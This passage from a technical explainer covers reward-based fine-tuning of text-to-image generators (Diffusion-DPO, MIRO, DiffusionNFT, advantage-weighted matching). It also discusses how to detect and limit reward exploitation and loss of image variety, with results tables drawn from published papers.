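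These weights are never negative, so the generator keeps learning from its bad images. Suppose that 10% of its images for a prompt are good and score 0.9, and the other 90% are bad and score 0.3. The good images then have a total weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the bad ones 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A generator that fits the weighted images perfectly makes a good image 0.09 / 0.36 = 25% of the time, up from 10%. The other 75% of its output is still bad because each bad image pulls the velocity towards itself, though less strongly than a good image does.

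The result also depends on the score's zero point. If every score were 5 points higher, the weights would be 5.9 and 5.3, and the share of good images would rise only to 11%. A score trained on comparisons has no natural zero, so the raw score makes a poor weight.

Training on images from a distribution p with weights w teaches the model a distribution proportional to p · w. Weighting images from the reference model by exp( r / β ) therefore gives the tilted distribution, which is the exact solution of the objective with a KL penalty. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a target of this form as the basis of many generative methods. With β = 0.1, good images in the example would make up 98% of the output. But nearly all the weight then falls on a few images, and if good ones are rare, the developer has to generate a large training set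 and uses very little of it.

Lee and colleagues also used FID to measure how much the generator's other abilities declined. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and a lower score is better.

| Training images | FID | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Images with human labels | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| The same, plus 16,000 unlabelled generated images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
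| The same, plus 625,000 web images | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Nine people then judged each comparison on 120 prompts. In 50% of comparisons, at least seven of them said the fine-tuned model's images matched the prompt better than the original's. A filter that chose the best 4 of 16 images from the original model did almost as well, with 46% against random images, and didn't lower image quality. In direct comparisons between the two, the fine-tuned model won on match with at least seven votes 20% of the time, and the filter 10%. On quality, the fine-tuned model won 3% and the filter 20%. So this training improved match only slightly more than a small filter did, and it produced lower-quality images.

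Caption labelling, another early method, retrains the generator on both good and bad images but adds a phrase such as "bad image" to the captions of the bad ones. The generator then mostly learns to associate the bad images with that phrase. Users leave the phrase out of their prompts, and classifier-free guidance can steer away from it. In the 2023 comparison, this method was called "dataset filtering" and came closest to ReFL.

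### Learning from pairs with Diffusion-DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which comes from language models, trains the generator on pairs of images without using a score at all. It starts from the tilted distribution and solves the formula for the score:

r(x) = β · log( p*(x) / p_ref(x) ) + β · log Z

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two images' scores, so log Z, which is the same for every image for a given prompt, cancels. The developer can therefore use the generator's own probabilities to predict which of two images people prefer, and train the generator directly on that prediction.

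A diffusion model doesn't supply these probabilities cheaply. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) sets out how Diffusion-DPO, from 2023, gets around this. Jensen's inequality replaces the loss for a whole denoising path with an upper bound that involves one step at a time, and ordinary denoising errors then stand in for each step's log-probability. In practice, the developer adds noise to both images at a random time t and measures the squared prediction error of the generator, e, and of the reference model, e_ref. With + for the better image and − for the worse, the loss, which *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) writes out in slightly different notation, is

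loss = −log σ( B · [ ( e_ref⁺ − e⁺ ) − ( e_ref⁻ − e⁻ ) ] )

B combines β, the number of denoising steps and a weight for the time t. The bracket is the generator's improvement over the reference model on the better image minus its improvement on the worse one. If the reference model's error is 0.50 on both, and the generator's is 0.48 on the better image and 0.53 on the worse, the bracket is 0.05. With B = 20, the predicted preference is σ(1.0), or 73%, and the loss is 0.31.

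Errors of 0.55 and 0.60 give the same loss. The generator can therefore get worse at denoising the preferred images, as long as its error on the others grows more.

The pairs can come from people or from a reward model. With a reward model, the developer generates several images per prompt and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest. The loss uses only the order, so a score difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 1.0 unless the developer drops close pairs. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents DPO as a way to avoid reinforcement learning's constant need for fresh samples and the risk that training will exploit flaws in the reward model. Labelling the pairs with a reward model brings back that risk, although training on a fixed set of pairs can't uncover new flaws.

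The set stays fixed because the developer makes it once, often with an older generator. The better image of a pair may be worse than what the current generator normally makes, in which case lowering the error on it means imitating the older model. The set also lacks the current generator's own mistakes. If the older model drew deformed hands and the new one draws good hands with waxy skin, the pairs correct a fault the new model doesn't have and do nothing about the skin. More generally, Dong and colleagues explain that learning from a fixed dataset works only where the dataset covers what the best generator would produce.

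Some variants relax these requirements. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that D3PO takes its noisy latents from the model's own denoising instead of adding noise to finished images. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists several variants, including Diffusion-KTO, which needs only single images marked good or bad.

### Asking for a high score

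Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025), in *MIRO*, take the idea behind caption labelling much further, with seven scores in place of one phrase, and from the very start of training. They scored 16 million captioned web images with seven models, including ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and an aesthetic score. For each model, they sorted the scores into bins with equal numbers of images, which puts all seven on a common scale. The generator receives the seven bin numbers, s, along with the caption, and its loss is otherwise the ordinary one:

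‖ v(xₜ, t, c, s) − (ε − x₀) ‖²

After training, the user asks for the top bin on every score. Guidance exaggerates the difference between asking for high scores and asking for low ones:

v = v(high) + ω · [ v(high) − v(low) ]

MIRO argues against the usual sequence of training on web images, then on a selected subset, then against a reward, because each stage narrows what the generator can make and the discarded images still contain information. For example, a blurry photograph of a heron still shows what a heron looks like. A model trained with MIRO can learn this from the photograph, and also learn that such photographs score badly.

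The table compares MIRO with the same network trained without scores. In two of the experiments, a vision-language model had rewritten half of the captions in more detail.

| Model | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without scores, web captions | 0.52 | 5.18 | 0.52 | 21.2 |
| MIRO, web captions | 0.57 | 6.28 | 1.06 | 22.0 |
| Without scores, half rewritten captions | 0.57 | 4.96 | 0.52 | 21.1 |
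| MIRO, half rewritten captions | 0.68 | 6.28 | 1.11 | 22.0 |
| The same, asked for less aesthetic appeal | 0.75 | 5.24 | 1.18 | 22.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.67 | 6.56 | 1.19 | 22.9 |

MIRO also learned faster than the model trained without scores, matching its final ImageReward score 3.3 times sooner and its final aesthetic score 19 times sooner. A single MIRO image beat the best of 128 from the other model on the aesthetic score and HPSv2. On ImageReward, MIRO needed 8 images to match the other model's best of 128.

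MIRO compares impressively with FLUX.1-dev for a network with 0.36 billion parameters against 12 billion, and it needs about 370 times less computation per image. Part of that saving probably comes from its smaller pictures, which are only 256 pixels on each side. FLUX.1-dev also leads on the preference scores until MIRO's image is chosen from 128 candidates. Some of the gain from choosing carries over to scores that weren't used to make the choice. Selecting by HPSv2 raised ImageReward from 1.11 to 1.35, well above FLUX.1-dev's score, but raised PickScore only to 22.5, still below FLUX.1-dev's. No people rated the images.

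MIRO's most useful property is that users can change the requested scores after training, which they can't do with a generator trained against a fixed reward. A version trained with the aesthetic score alone reached 6.65 on that score but only 0.33 on GenEval. Training with all seven scores reduced this conflict, and lowering one requested score then raised GenEval from 0.68 to 0.75 without retraining.

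Dufour and colleagues also prove that MIRO preserves the variety of its training data. But the proof averages over all score levels, and a user who always asks for the top bins gets only the highest-scoring part of that variety. In *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025), a team with some of the same members found smaller gains. With training images from ImageNet alone, MIRO raised GenEval by 5 points and ImageReward from −0.12 to 0.29, less than a simple technique for mixing training images had achieved. A developer who already has a generator can add the scores by fine-tuning, which worked almost as well as training from scratch.

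### Pushing away from bad images

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, returned to fresh samples and let the bad ones push the generator away. Each round goes as follows:

1. Generate 24 images for each of 48 prompts, with any sampler and without guidance, and keep only the finished images.
2. Subtract the group's average from each score, divide by a scaling factor, cut the result off at −1 and 1 to get a, and set r = (1 + a) / 2. The best images then have an r near 1 and the worst an r near 0.
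3. Add noise to each image, as in ordinary training, and update the weights with the loss below.
4. Move the model that generates the images part of the way towards the newly trained one.

Let v_old be the velocity from the model that made the images, v the velocity from the model in training, and b a positive number that sets the strength. The loss uses two mixtures of them:

v⁺ = v_old + b · ( v − v_old )

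v⁻ = v_old − b · ( v − v_old )

loss = r · ‖ v⁺ − (ε − x₀) ‖² + (1 − r) · ‖ v⁻ − (ε − x₀) ‖²

The second mixture is the mirror image of the first, so fitting v⁻ to a bad image moves v the opposite way. For a single image, the loss is smallest at

v = v_old + ( (2r − 1) / b ) · [ (ε − x₀) − v_old ]

Suppose one number in the old velocity is 0.40, the matching number in the image's true velocity is 0.60, and b = 1. Training moves the number to 0.60 if r = 1, leaves it at 0.40 if r = 0.5 (an average image), and moves it to 0.20 if r = 0. The factor 2r − 1 is the cut-off advantage a from step 2, so it is a weight that can be negative. The push away from a bad image stops at a definite value, here 0.20.

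Zheng and colleagues found that rewards collapsed almost at once when they left out the term for bad images. They contrast this with language models, where training on good outputs alone is a strong baseline. They don't explain the collapse further, but a generator that trains repeatedly on its own pictures probably also amplifies their small defects, and without bad examples nothing counteracts this. The pace of step 4 also mattered. Replacing the sampling model completely after each round led to fast early progress and then collapse, while replacing it very slowly made training impractically slow.

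Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained against five rewards: GenEval's detector, text-reading software, PickScore, CLIP and HPSv2.1. The Flow-GRPO models were each trained against one reward. None of these models was trained against ImageReward.

| Model | GenEval | Text | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | 0.204 | −0.58 |
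| Untrained, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval reward | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 0.274 | 1.06 |
| Flow-GRPO, text reward | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.280 | 0.95 |
| Flow-GRPO, PickScore reward | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 0.316 | 1.29 |
| DiffusionNFT, five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.331 | 1.49 |

A single DiffusionNFT model nearly matched or beat each Flow-GRPO model on the reward that model was trained on. It also runs without guidance, which halves the computation needed for each image. In separate tests with a single reward, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in wall-clock time. On GenEval, it reached 0.98 in about 1,000 rounds, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Part of the speed comes from training without guidance. Images from the ordinary noise-free sampler also gave better results than images from a noisy one,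 especially with PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that predict an average velocity over a long jump.

### Advantage-weighted matching

A simpler rule multiplies the ordinary loss by the advantage, which is negative for below-average images. Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, a different team from DanceGRPO's, use

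loss = A · ‖ v(xₜ, t, c) − (ε − x₀) ‖² + β · ‖ v − v_ref ‖²

with weights for the time t left out here. If A is positive, training pulls the velocity towards the image, and if A is negative, it pushes the velocity away. By itself, the first term would reward moving ever further from a bad image, so the second term has to hold the velocity back. The reference velocity v_ref usually comes from the frozen original generator. In their experiments, however, it comes from a moving average of recent versions, so the penalty limits the speed of change more than the total distance.

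They derived the rule by asking what DDPO really optimises. A policy gradient compares the network's prediction with the next latent on the path, and that latent contains fresh noise. They proved that, apart from errors due to the finite step size, this has the same average effect as comparing it with the finished image, but a larger variance. The extra variance for each number in the latent, for a step from time t to an earlier time s, is

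(1 − t)² s² / ( t² · [ t² (1 − s)² − s² (1 − t)² ] )

At t = 0.5, a step of 0.1 adds 3.2 to the variance of a policy gradient's target, and a step of 0.02 adds 23. The finished image's own variance at that time averages at most 4, so with short steps most of the target's variation is avoidable noise. Small generators trained from scratch with noisy targets of this kind produced consistently worse images for the same amount of training.

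The table gives GPU-hours needed to reach about the same score. Advantage-weighted matching was slightly ahead in the first two rows.

| Generator and reward | Flow-GRPO | Advantage-weighted matching | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 416 | 22 | 19.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 956 | 28 | 34.7 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text | 344 | 40 | 8.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 339 | 50 | 6.8 |

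An earlier version of the paper put the range at 8 to 24 times. The GenEval figure is uncertain, because the current version gives 16.5 times in the text and 8 times in a caption. The smaller gains on FLUX.1-dev may better reflect the effect of the rule itself, because advantage-weighted matching trains without guidance, which saves a lot of computation on Stable Diffusion but little on a generator that barely needs guidance. Progress also slows as the score rises. Reaching a PickScore of 24.03 on Stable Diffusion took 992 GPU-hours in total, 36 times as many as reaching 23.11.

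Advantage-weighted matching has the same form of solution as DiffusionNFT when good and bad images are equally likely to lie behind a noisy latent, which is nearly true early in denoising. The average advantage is then zero, and the loss is smallest when v equals v_ref plus 1/β times the average of A · (ε − x₀). DiffusionNFT's solution replaces v_ref with v_old, A with 2r − 1, and β with b. The DiffusionNFT loss has no term that ties the generator to its original version, so the generator can drift far from it over a long run. Advantage-weighted matching has such a term when v_ref comes from the frozen original, but not when it comes from the moving average used in the experiments.

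### When retraining is only a filter

Generating images once, keeping the best of each eight and training on them teaches the model to imitate a best-of-8 filter. A model that copied the winners perfectly would have exactly the distribution that the filter returns, so no image would become more than eight times as likely. Training on images with positive weights has a similar limit, set by the largest weight relative to the average. MIRO without guidance also amounts to a filter, applied to the training data. Training can still save compute over many requests, and it can do slightly better than the filter because successes on one prompt help with others.

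Generating new images in every round removes the limit, because each round starts from the generator trained in the previous one. RAFT can therefore do more than filter the original generator's images, but it only moves the generator toward whatever the reward model ranks first. DPO on old pairs does train on bad images, but not on ones made by the current generator.

DiffusionNFT and advantage-weighted matching both combine fresh images with negative weights, and both provide a true training signal. Xue and colleagues' proof links advantage-weighted matching directly to policy gradients. Zhang and Liu found that Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method, improved spatial relations in ways that ordinary filtering could not, so similar gains should be possible with these methods too. Neither team measured pass@k, so this remains an inference. The GenEval scores support it loosely. DiffusionNFT's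 best model scores 0.98 with one image per prompt, while the untrained model's pass@32 averages about 0.92 over the six skills in Zhang and Liu's stricter test.

Both methods also share Flow-GRPO's main limitation, which is that the generator learns nothing from a prompt in any round where all the images for that prompt fail in the same way.

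## Detecting and limiting reward exploitation and loss of variety

Any of these training methods can raise the reward model's score without giving people better images. This is reward exploitation, which most papers call reward hacking. Training can also make the images for a prompt increasingly similar, even if the reward model scores each image accurately. The two failures often appear together, but they have different causes and need partly different remedies.

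### One generator under four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared the effects of four rewards on one generator. They trained Janus-Pro, which makes images token by token, for about 3,000 steps on the same prompts with each reward. The first reward was HPS, a preference score built on CLIP. The second was an object detector, Grounding DINO, and the third was ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS with the detector.

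Each run mainly raised the score it was trained on and closely related ones. The detector and prompt-match runs got worse on preference, beauty and technical quality. The HPS run improved on preference and beauty but followed the prompt less closely, and its measures began to collapse soon after step 1,200. PickScore and UnifiedReward, which none of the runs trained on, did not rise steadily in any run. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

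The pictures from the HPS run had vivid backgrounds and unrealistically saturated colours, and adding the detector did not fix this. The detector and prompt-match runs produced plain scenes with the object in the middle. Under all four rewards, some pictures contained distorted objects, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images to test whether the scorers detect such defects. The two images in each pair shared a prompt, and people had marked one as clean and the other as defective. A tie counts as half a correct answer.

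| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM (prompt match) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO (detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 7 percentage points, so HPS did no better than guessing. The detector's 58% has a different meaning because the detector usually gave both images the same score. Ties provide no signal for a policy gradient, so this reward does not discourage deformed hands but rarely encourages them either. The aesthetic score was higher for the defective image in 58% of pairs, so training on it encourages more defective images.

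Hong and colleagues' own remedy is ArtifactReward, which scores an image by the probability that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts. They leave the model's weights unchanged and refine the question instead. A language model repeatedly examines the wrong answers and rewrites the question, and the procedure keeps the versions that best separate clean from defective images. The final question names irregular lighting, odd object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The procedure needed only about 200 labelled images. If some of those images also appear in the 202 test pairs, the 80% is too high.

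Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each training run. GPT-4o graded the results on the WISE benchmark, whose overall grade is weighted 70% on consistency with the prompt, 20% on realism and 10% on beauty.

| Training reward | Smaller model, reward alone | Smaller model, with ArtifactReward | Larger model, reward alone | Larger model, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.278 | – | 0.469 | – |
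| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Detector | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| Prompt match | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS and detector | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |
| T2I-R1's mixture | 0.392 | 0.404 | 0.516 | 0.535 |

Realism rose in all ten comparisons, with the largest gain, from 0.47 to 0.66, for the larger model trained on HPS. Beauty fell in seven of them, probably because the colours became less exaggerated. The realism gain is not very surprising, since GPT-4o's realism grade measures much the same thing as ArtifactReward. But consistency with the prompt also rose in nine of the ten, which is better evidence of a real improvement, although no people judged the trained models.

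Every run on the smaller model earned a higher overall grade than the untrained row, even with defects counted, so exploitation cancelled only part of the gain. On the larger model, however, training on HPS alone made the generator worse than before. Krea, a developer covered in the later section on released generators, also trains with an artefact reward.

### Signs to watch for during training

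The training score keeps rising even when the model is exploiting the reward or losing variety, so developers need other evidence from saved checkpoints. Five changes are worth looking for.

- Other measures fall while the training score rises. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text without a KL penalty. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93 in 600 steps, while GenEval fell from 0.63 to 0.52 and HPSv3 from 9.70 to 8.11.
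- One colour scheme or background spreads across unrelated prompts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, saw FLUX.1-dev's pictures turn unnaturally dark when they trained it on UnifiedReward, and oversaturated when they used HPSv2. Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025), in *ImageReFL*, found the same small spots of light in the backgrounds after training with ReFL.
- Limbs multiply, objects merge or straight edges bend. Most scorers miss these defects, so a person has to look.
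- Attractive pictures leave out details of the prompt. *AutoRubric-T2I* gives an example from training on HPSv3, where an appealing image centred on a person scored highly but broke the prompt's specific requirements.
- Different seeds give increasingly similar images, with the same face, pose or camera angle.

A second preference score is a weak check for reward exploitation, because preference models share many biases. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the model's PickScore improved from 22.42 to 22.62, its ImageReward score from 1.27 to 1.34 and its aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.20. But its score on a detailed test of prompt following fell from 61.3 to 58.8, and its score on that test's style questions fell from 83.9 to 75.2. At least one check should therefore measure something other than preference.

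Fifty prompts with eight fixed seeds each are enough for a regular inspection. They give 400 images per checkpoint and, for each prompt, 28 pairs of images for measuring how much the images vary. Because the seeds stay the same, a person can compare images from two checkpoints side by side to see what training changed.

### Whether the score or the optimiser is at fault

Researchers disagree about the cause of exploitation. Hong and colleagues blame the reward models, and their 202 pairs support this view. *AutoRubric-T2I* argues that a single number for prompt match, structure and beauty lets a generator offset failures in one with gains in another. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) points to sharp peaks in the score, where a tiny change to an image raises its score a lot. Sharpness correlated with human preference at −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward.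 The paper proposes replacing an image's score with the lowest score among slightly altered versions of it. An image that scores 0.9 but drops to 0.5 after a slight change would then rank below one that drops only from 0.8 to 0.78.

Other papers attribute exploitation to the training algorithm. According to *Explore or Converge?* (2026), using one final score for every denoising step leads to exploitation by encouraging repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) attributes exploitation to the clipping of probability ratios. The clipping limits are fixed around 1, but according to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, the average ratio drifts below 1 during training. If the average is 0.995 and the upper limit is 1.001, a step's ratio can rise 0.6% above average before it is clipped, instead of the intended 0.1%. GRPO-Guard therefore divides each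 ratio by the average. Wang and colleagues attribute exploitation to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies the differences between nearly identical scores. They call this effect illusory advantage.

He and colleagues tested that last explanation by keeping the text-reading reward and removing only the division. Text accuracy after 600 steps was 0.92, compared with 0.93 with the division. The aesthetic score recovered about half of what it had lost and GenEval a little under half, but HPSv3 recovered only 13%. All three stayed below the untrained model's level.

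The optimiser makes exploitation worse, but most of the drop in HPSv3 score comes from the reward. The OCR reward doesn't measure whether a picture is ugly, and a better optimiser can't supply that information. The optimiser mostly affects how quickly and erratically training moves towards what the reward favours. Removing the division is still worthwhile because it has no downside and leaves more time to stop training.

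### Holding the generator back

The KL penalty limits improvements as well as exploits. When He and colleagues trained on GenEval with β = 0.01 and no division by the standard deviation, the HPSv3 score stayed at 10.17, while it fell to 6.91 without the penalty. But after the same 2,000 steps, the GenEval score had reached only 0.81 with the penalty, compared with 0.94 without it.

The penalty can also slow the learning of new skills. In another experiment, the training prompts asked for one to nine objects and the test asked for ten. The untrained model drew ten correctly 1% of the time. After 2,000 steps, it did so 28% of the time without a penalty, 27% with β = 0.01 and 9% with β = 0.04. A longer run might close some of that gap, as Flow-GRPO's did on GenEval, so part of the penalty's effect is to require more computation rather than to lower final quality.

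Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint from before the pictures deteriorate. It requires only saved weights and regular inspection. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) rightly objects that it leaves the causes of exploitation in place, but this matters mainly when the score becomes misleading before the generator has learned much. When Ban and colleagues trained on a preference score alone, for example, their best checkpoint was hardly better than the original model. Early stopping is less effective against loss of variety. In Sorokin and colleagues' ReFL runs, variety fell throughout training as the score rose, so stopping at any point meant losing some variety.

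A developer who trained a LoRA adapter can weaken it afterwards. If W₀ stands for the original weights and ΔW for the adapter's contribution, the generator runs with

W = W₀ + s · ΔW

where s = 1 gives the trained model and s = 0 the original. Trying s = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the 400 inspection images takes 1,600 images and no training. The drawback is that a smaller s weakens real improvements along with the exploits. The effect isn't proportional either, because the network is not linear, so someone has to compare the pictures at each setting.

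Ban and colleagues average adapters from separate runs with different reward settings. With three adapters, a weight change that all three share keeps its full size, while one that appears in a single adapter shrinks to a third. This should weaken exploits specific to one setting, but it won't remove a bias that all the rewards share.

### Changing what earns a reward

Combining rewards works if an exploit that raises one score lowers another. Wang and colleagues found that adding CLIP to HPSv2 as a reward raised FLUX.1-dev's result on their prompt-following test from 58.8 to 61.8, slightly above the untrained model's 61.3. Some oversaturation remained. Hong and colleagues saw the same with HPS and the detector. Neither of those scorers reliably penalises deformed objects, so combining them was unlikely to fix that problem. Combining rewards also weakens training toward the main goal. When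 He and colleagues gave 80% of the weight to text accuracy and 10% each to an aesthetic score and ImageReward, text accuracy rose much more slowly.

Ban and colleagues use detectors for known exploits as vetoes instead of adding their scores to the reward. Some detectors examine a single image, for example to find meaningless lettering. Others compare the image with the original model's image for the same prompt, which makes it easier to detect when a requested cartoon has become more like a photograph. Another model first checks whether the fault applies to the prompt, since a photographic look is not a fault when the prompt asks for a photograph. If a detector then finds the fault, the image loses any positive preference reward, so a standardised preference score of 1.5 becomes 0 but a score of −0.5 does not change.

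Passing a detector that can only veto images earns the generator no reward by itself, whereas a bonus for clean images would give it a new target to exploit. But the developer has to know about an exploit in advance to build a detector for it, and each detector requires more calls to a large vision-language model.

In Pref-GRPO, a judge compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Wang and colleagues argue that people and models judge similar images more reliably by comparing them than by scoring each one. They also argue that win rates spread out more than scores do, which avoids illusory advantage.

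The second argument is weaker than it looks, because Pref-GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation. If the judge ranks the four images from the earlier example in the same order as their nearly identical scores, 0.271 to 0.274, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. After centring and scaling, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as with the raw scores. Win rates do help against outliers. With scores of 0.270, 0.271, 0.272 and 0.300, the last image gets an advantage of 1.73 from its score but only 1.34 from its win rate, and raising its score further doesn't increase the advantage from its win rate.

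Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with 64 GPUs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the results on their prompt-following test.

| Training reward | Overall | Logical reasoning | Text | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 61.3 | 30.9 | 32.2 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 28.2 | 31.3 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 32.1 | 34.4 | 1.38 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 44.1 | 47.1 | 1.44 |

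Pref-GRPO also avoided the dark and oversaturated looks. But its judge was UnifiedReward-Think, which generates reasoning before giving a verdict and matches human preferences more often than the plain UnifiedReward in the row above. Much of the gain could come from the better judge, and an experiment that used the same judge for scores and comparisons would show whether it does. The method also requires a lot of computation, with 28 comparisons for a group of only eight images. He et al. add that it suits only preference rewards, and they recommend dropping the division instead.

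### Penalising only the suspicious images

GARDO, He and colleagues' own method, starts from the observation that a KL penalty is needed only where the score is wrong. To find those images, it ranks each batch by the training reward and by two other scorers, the aesthetic score and ImageReward:

suspicion = win rate on the training reward − average win rate on the other two

An image that beats 95% of its batch on text accuracy, but only 20% on beauty and 30% on ImageReward, gets a suspicion score of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, where 0.25 is the average of the two lower ranks. The KL penalty applies only to about the 10% of images with the highest suspicion scores. The beauty and ImageReward scorers aren't part of the reward, so they don't dilute the main goal, and both are small enough to add little computation.

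GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold or a set number of steps has passed. Otherwise the penalty would grow as the generator improved and eventually stop it from learning. Finally, GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from the most similar image in its group. This favours unusual images that are good without rewarding bad images for being unusual.

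The table shows training on text rendering for 600 steps. The variety column gives the average distance between images for the same prompt.

| Training | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 0.52 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| No penalty, no division | 0.92 | 0.57 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Penalty on every image, no division | 0.86 | 0.64 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
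| GARDO without the variety term | 0.91 | 0.63 | 9.22 | 19.9 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 0.65 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

GARDO learned almost as fast as training without a penalty and kept the other measures near their starting levels. When the reward was GenEval, it reached a score of 0.95 in 2,000 steps, the same as without a penalty. HPSv3 fell to 9.27 with GARDO, compared with 6.73 without a penalty.

A reference model that keeps moving does not limit how far the trained model can drift in total. When He and colleagues continued the text run to 1,400 steps, accuracy rose to 0.96, but GenEval fell from 0.65 to 0.60 and HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51. These main experiments also used task-specific rewards, which differ greatly from the two scorers used to flag suspected exploitation. If the training reward were itself a preference score, all three might give higher scores to saturated colour, and the gate would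 not detect the exploitation.

### Why variety falls even when the score is right

A reward model scores one image at a time, so if every image for the prompt "a portrait of a sailor" shows the same face from the same angle, each can still deserve its high score. This lack of variety is a problem for people who want several ideas to choose from and for people who generate many images and filter them.

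Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe how this comes about. Divide the images for a prompt into types, such as front and side views. Let w be one type's share of the output, r its average score and r̄ the average over all images. With no penalty, training changes the share at the rate

dw/dt = w · ( r − r̄ )

An image type that scores above average gains share, and it gains faster as its share grows. Suppose the score is perfect, 51% of people prefer front views to side views, and the two types start with equal shares. The Bradley-Terry gap between them is 0.04, so the ratio of front views to side views grows as e raised to 0.04 · t, and front views make up 99% of the output at t = 115. If 80% of people preferred front views, this would happen at t = 3.3. A slight preference therefore leads to the same outcome, only later, and the 49% who prefer side views almost never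 get one.

With a KL penalty, the process stops at the tilted distribution, which in this example has 73% front views at β = 0.04 and 98% at β = 0.01. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why real training can do worse. Both the reward and the penalty act only on images that the current generator produces, so once side views stop appearing in the training groups, the penalty cannot bring them back.

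Flow-GRPO's KL penalty is weakest in the early denoising steps, which largely decide how varied the images are. When Liu, Huang and colleagues had images share the first third of these steps and then diverge, the sharing accounted for about 66% of the total loss of variety.

### Methods that preserve variety

Sorokin and colleagues use the original model for the early denoising steps. In the simplest version, combined generation, the reward-trained model runs the remaining steps. With an ordinary ReFL model, this improved the pictures enough only if the trained model ran at least half of the steps.

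ImageReFL trains the generator to make its improvements in later denoising steps. It adds noise to a real photograph, has the generator denoise it, and uses the reward gradient from the final step. The ordinary denoising loss and an ordinary ReFL update at every fourth training step limit overfitting. The table shows results for SDXL after training against HPSv2.1, with 40 denoising steps per image.

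| Method | Steps by the original model | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Match with prompt (CLIP) | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 0 | 39.3 | 1.48 | 32.0 | 0.153 |
| ReFL, combined generation | 20 | 37.0 | 1.45 | 33.7 | 0.232 |
| ImageReFL | 35 | 37.0 | 1.52 | 33.6 | 0.212 |

Only the training reward fell noticeably, which suggests that much of ReFL's lead on that reward was exploitation. In a study across two generators and two rewards, 20 participants found ImageReFL's images more varied than ReFL's in 69% to 77% of comparisons. They also found them more attractive in 69% to 73% of comparisons in three of the four settings, but in only 46% for the fourth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPSv2.1.

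Sorokin and colleagues name the need for two sets of weights as a main limitation, though a LoRA adapter that switches on partway through sampling would avoid most of that. The extra computation is harder to avoid because the original model needs classifier-free guidance and the trained one doesn't. With 35 original steps and 5 trained ones, sampling takes 75 network runs, compared with 40 for ReFL. Leaving the early steps untrained also gives up most of the chance to improve layout, so this method is a poor choice for a generator that puts objects in the wrong places.

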